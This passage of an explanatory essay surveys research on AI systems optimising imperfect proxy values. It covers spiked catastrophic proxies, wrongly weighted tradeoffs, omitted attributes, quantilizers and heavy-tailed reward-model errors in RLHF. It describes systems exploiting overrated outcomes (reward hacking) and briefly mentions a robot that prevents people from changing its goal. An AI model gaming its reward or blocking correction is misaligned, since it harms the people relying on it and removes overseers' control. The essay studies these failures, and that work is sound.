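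Even with that protection, optimising a proxy can cause frequent crashes. Suppose the value of letting both trains go straight is raised to 1. The threshold rises from one quarter to one half. But a proxy whose only mistake is giving the crash a value of 1 rates the crash as highly as the best state. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts from equal probabilities would end up causing a crash half the time. The proxy doesn't count as catastrophic, because some other optimiser would let both trains go straight. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that proxies outside their definition of catastrophic can still do harm.

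### A thin spike

It might seem that the trouble comes from treating states as unrelated to each other. In the physical world, similar states usually have similar values. Cross and colleagues therefore also consider a world described by $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions must be continuous, and each must reach both 0 and 1 somewhere, which fixes the scale. The similarity condition now ignores errors up to a tolerance $\alpha$ and requires larger ones to be rare:

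$$\Pr\bigl[\,|g(x) - f(x)| > \alpha\,\bigr] < \beta$$

They prove that for every human value function, and every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1, a catastrophic proxy passes. This holds whatever probability density the testers sample the states from. Sampling from a density rules out putting a positive share of the tests on a single point.

As an example of the construction, suppose one number $x$ describes the world and $f(x) = x$, so the worst state is 0. Tests are spread evenly, the tolerance is 0.1, and errors may exceed it in at most 1% of tests.

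1. Flatten the extremes, so that the proxy equals $x$ but never goes below 0.05 or above 0.95. No error so far exceeds the tolerance.
2. Add a spike at the worst state that rises to 1 and has a width of 0.003.
3. Add a downward spike somewhere else, say at $x = 0.5$, so that the proxy also reaches 0. It can extend 0.003 on each side.

The two spikes cover 0.9% of the line, so the proxy passes the test. But its single highest point is the worst state, and every optimiser eventually concentrates there. With thinner spikes, the proxy could pass a stricter test and still be highest at the worst state.

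The spike in this example is very steep, with the value falling by 0.95 over a distance of 0.003. A limit on steepness would exclude it, although Cross and colleagues don't consider one. Suppose that neither function changes by more than $L$ times the largest change in any coordinate, and that the testers sample evenly. A large error at one point then forces errors in the neighbourhood, which take up some minimum share of the world. Working this out gives a limit on the largest error $M$:

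$$M \leq \alpha + 2L\,\beta^{1/n}$$

With $L = 2$, a tolerance of 0.01 and a rate of one in a million, the formula gives 0.05 for a world with three dimensions. By the bound for the largest error, the loss is at most 0.10. With ten dimensions the formula gives 1.01, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Smoothness therefore helps in worlds with few dimensions, but a world of many atoms has far too many for random tests to cover.

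Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, which doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. They call the spiked function "not particularly natural". To calculate the probability of a catastrophic proxy, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible value function. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, which would make an isolated spike less likely. But a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, so we can make the probability we assign to a given function as high or low as we like by choosing the language.

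### The right attributes with the wrong weights

A more natural kind of error is to value all the right things but trade them off wrongly. In Cross and colleagues' last model, human value depends on a list of attributes, such as happiness or the number of cats, and more of any attribute is better when the others stay the same. Training guarantees that the agent's value function also increases with every attribute. Cross and colleagues call such a function a *tradeoff proxy*.

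How badly optimising a proxy can turn out depends on which combinations of attributes are possible. A possible combination is *efficient* if no other has more of one attribute and no less of any other attribute. Optimising a tradeoff proxy always leads to an efficient combination. If the set of possible combinations is bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if humans value some efficient combination at $\eta$ or less. Every efficient combination, including the worst one, is the unique optimum of some tradeoff proxy.

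Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about customer satisfaction, $a$, and the number of meals served, $b$. It can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many bad meals. At least one tradeoff proxy would make it abandon satisfaction completely.

The loss varies a great deal. The table is an addition to their example and takes human value to be $2a + b$. The curved limit allows any combination with $a^2 + b^2 \leq 1$, and the straight limit allows any with $a + b \leq 1$. Each entry is the share of the best achievable value that the agent delivers.

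| Agent's value function | Curved limit | Straight limit |
|---|---|---|
| $2a + 1.1b$ | 99.9% | 100% |
| $a + 2b$ | 80% | 50% |
| Worst tradeoff proxy | 45% | 50% |

A 10% error in one weight barely lowers the value of the outcome in either restaurant, as Grace would expect. Swapping the weights lowers it by 20% under the curved limit, where the agent still compromises between meals and satisfaction, and by 50% under the straight limit, where the agent serves as many meals as it can and ignores satisfaction.

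Total catastrophe is much harder to produce. The worst possible restaurant serves no meals and satisfies nobody, and no function that increases with both attributes would choose it. Cross and colleagues prove that a completely catastrophic tradeoff proxy requires a possible combination that is neither better in every respect nor worse in every respect than any other. Such a combination exists if, for example, the possible combinations form a suitably tilted diamond, which they describe as unnatural. At the other extreme, if one combination is best for every attribute, no tradeoff proxy does any harm.

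### Missing attributes

The results are worse when the proxy leaves something out, as in Yudkowsky's examples. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a robot in a world with limited resources, whose goal depends on only some of the attributes people care about. They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal.

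One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's goal. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality, and 7 units each of diversity and well-being.

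| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system first makes things better, because revenue and engagement quality were scarce. It passes through the best possible state and continues until people are worse off than at the start.

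The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being never fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to states of the world that are either impossible or very bad, and an attribute missing from the robot's value model must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can produce an unlimited loss. Suppose two attributes can add up to at most 10 and human value is $-2^{-a} - 2^{-b}$. With 5 of each, the value is about −0.06. A robot that counts only $a$ will lower $b$ to make room for more $a$. Human value falls to about −32 when $b$ reaches −5, and to about −1,024 when $b$ reaches −10.

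Their theorem about omitted attributes has a stronger conclusion than the one about tradeoff proxies, but it also needs stronger conditions. Under those conditions, every proxy that omits an attribute eventually does harm, whatever weights it gives to the rest. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximising a proxy is harmful. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth objects that omitting attributes is only one way to simplify values, and that a proxy may instead depend on every attribute in a simpler way than people's values do. Cross and colleagues' own theorem about tradeoffs covers some proxies of that kind.

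Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute missing from the proxy at its present level. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but the robot must avoid affecting things that nobody has listed for it. The second is for people to keep changing the goal. At each stage, they work out how much value an extra unit of resources would add through each attribute, and let the robot trade only between the attributes that would add the most and the least. If the robot also holds all other attributes constant and returns are diminishing, this leads to the best possible state.

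In the recommendation example, people would tell the system to increase revenue at the expense of diversity, then to increase engagement at the expense of well-being, and stop when all four reached 5. Each version of the goal is seriously incomplete, but none is used long enough to do much damage. The method fails if the robot changes the world faster than people can respond, or prevents them from changing its goal.

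### Limiting the optimisation

A system with an imperfect proxy can also be safe if it doesn't fully maximise the proxy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents a design by Jessica Taylor called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected value according to the proxy and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the person, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

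A quantilizer never takes any action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does. If some actions cause hidden harm, the expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of imitation. The limit is 10 times for a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions, and 100 times for the top 1%. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected proxy value.

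This makes the average error useful again. Let $e$ be the proxy's average error when we draw actions from $\gamma$. Let $Q$ be the quantilizer that uses the proxy, and $Q^*$ the one that uses true values with the same $q$. Under either of them, the average error is at most $e/q$, so

$$\mathbf{E}_{Q}[u] \;\geq\; \mathbf{E}_{Q}[\tilde u] - \frac{e}{q} \;\geq\; \mathbf{E}_{Q^*}[\tilde u] - \frac{e}{q} \;\geq\; \mathbf{E}_{Q^*}[u] - \frac{2e}{q}$$

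The argument has the same steps as the one for the largest error. The middle step holds because $Q$ has the highest expected proxy value of any distribution that makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as $\gamma$ does. The loss from using the wrong values is at most $2e/q$. The table applies this bound to the million outcomes with one mistake, treating each outcome as an action and making them all equally likely under $\gamma$.

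| Fraction $q$ | Limit on the loss, $2e/q$ | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.855 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.895 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.891 |
| 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 0 |

Choosing from the top 1% gets within half a per cent of the best possible value and almost never hits the mistake. This works well partly because good actions are common in the example. If only one human action in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% is unlikely to pick that action. A $q$ small enough to make picking it likely would remove the guarantee, unless the proxy's average error were far below one in a billion.

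The guarantee also weakens when the system makes many choices. If it picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, it can be $10^{10}$ times as likely as a person to carry out some particular sequence. MIRI's list of situations in which quantilizers do badly includes repeated games and base distributions in which ordinary actions often have very high or very low value. In the second case the baseline is already dangerous, so limiting expected harm to 10 times the baseline gives little protection. A quantilizer might also delegate its task to a maximiser, though it would rarely do so if people rarely would.

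The direction of the errors also matters. The University of Cambridge's talk announcement *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) summarises the results of a paper by Ryan Carey. If the human demonstrations are good enough and the proxy overrates actions, quantilizing has a better guarantee than other strategies. If the proxy underrates them, either pure imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee. This agrees with the bound on the largest error, where only overrating makes a bad outcome attractive.

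### Errors with heavy tails

So far every value has had an upper limit. Without one, very large errors can determine which outcomes have the highest proxy values, even if such errors are extremely rare. Suppose an outcome's true value and the proxy's error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among outcomes with any given proxy value, the true value is on average half of it, so choosing outcomes with higher proxy values always raises the average true value. Now suppose that, in one case in a million, an additional error raises the proxy by 20.

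| Select outcomes with a proxy value above | Average true value, no blunders | Average true value, with blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 2.89 |
| 8 | 4.12 | 0.03 |

A proxy value above 8 normally requires both the true value and the error to be high, which happens less than once in a hundred million cases. Blunders are over a hundred times more common, so nearly every selected case is a blunder with an ordinary true value.

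The same thing happens at every scale if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that large errors become rarer much more slowly than under a bell curve. For example, the chance of an error larger than $t$ might fall only as $1/t^2$. If the true values are not heavy-tailed and are independent of the errors, then as selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected options returns to what it was before any selection. The optimisation is wasted, but it doesn't cause the ruin that Cross and colleagues describe unless the large errors happen to fall on terrible outcomes.

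If the true value has a heavier tail than the model's error, selecting outcomes with higher scores keeps yielding better outcomes, because a very high score is more likely to come from a high true value than from a large error.

Cross and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kwa and others on when this kind of failure is likely in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers who use that method commonly penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. This penalty may not prevent the failure. Suppose the original model writes a certain worthless reply once in $10^{12}$ tries, and the reward model overrates that reply by a million. The average error over the original model's replies is then one millionth. If training raises the reply's frequency to one in a thousand, the expected reward goes up by 1,000, although the replies are no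 better. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02.

A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6, from its base distribution, which is more than 200 times as far by this measure. Yet it writes the worthless reply at most once in $10^{10}$ tries, and its expected error is at most 0.0001. Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when a few replies become enormously more likely. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on limiting the increase for each reply separately.

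### What testing can support

In real systems, the proxy does sometimes rise while the true value falls. The language model trained with Lai and colleagues' more accurate reward model collapsed while its reward kept rising. Cross and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Gao and others, who measured how regret from over-optimisation changes with scale in language models of the GPT-3 family. These cases show that training on a reward model with a respectable average score can still fail. The failure in the spike example is total, but these cases don't show that real failures would be, because developers can usually see that the text has got worse and stop training.

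Suppose testers check a value model on 3,000 actions drawn at random from $\gamma$, the distribution a quantilizer would use, and find no serious misjudgement. They can then be 95% confident that the model seriously misjudges fewer than about one in 1,000 actions from $\gamma$.

| System that uses the value model | Limit on how often it takes a seriously misjudged action |
|---|---|
| Imitates the base distribution | 0.1% |
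| Picks from the top 10% | 1% |
| Picks from the top 1% | 10% |
| Maximises | None |

How much confidence the test results justify therefore depends heavily on how the system will use the model. They justify none about actions that people never take, because $\gamma$ doesn't include those actions.

Testers who want to trust a maximiser have to search for outcomes that its value model overrates, instead of sampling at random. Balogh and Jelasity's adversary did this kind of search with chess models. If testers search as widely and cleverly as the system eventually will and still find nothing, they have evidence about the largest error. But they must also be able to recognise a bad outcome that the value model rates highly. They can easily do this for a train crash, but it is much harder for a future unlike anything people have judged before.
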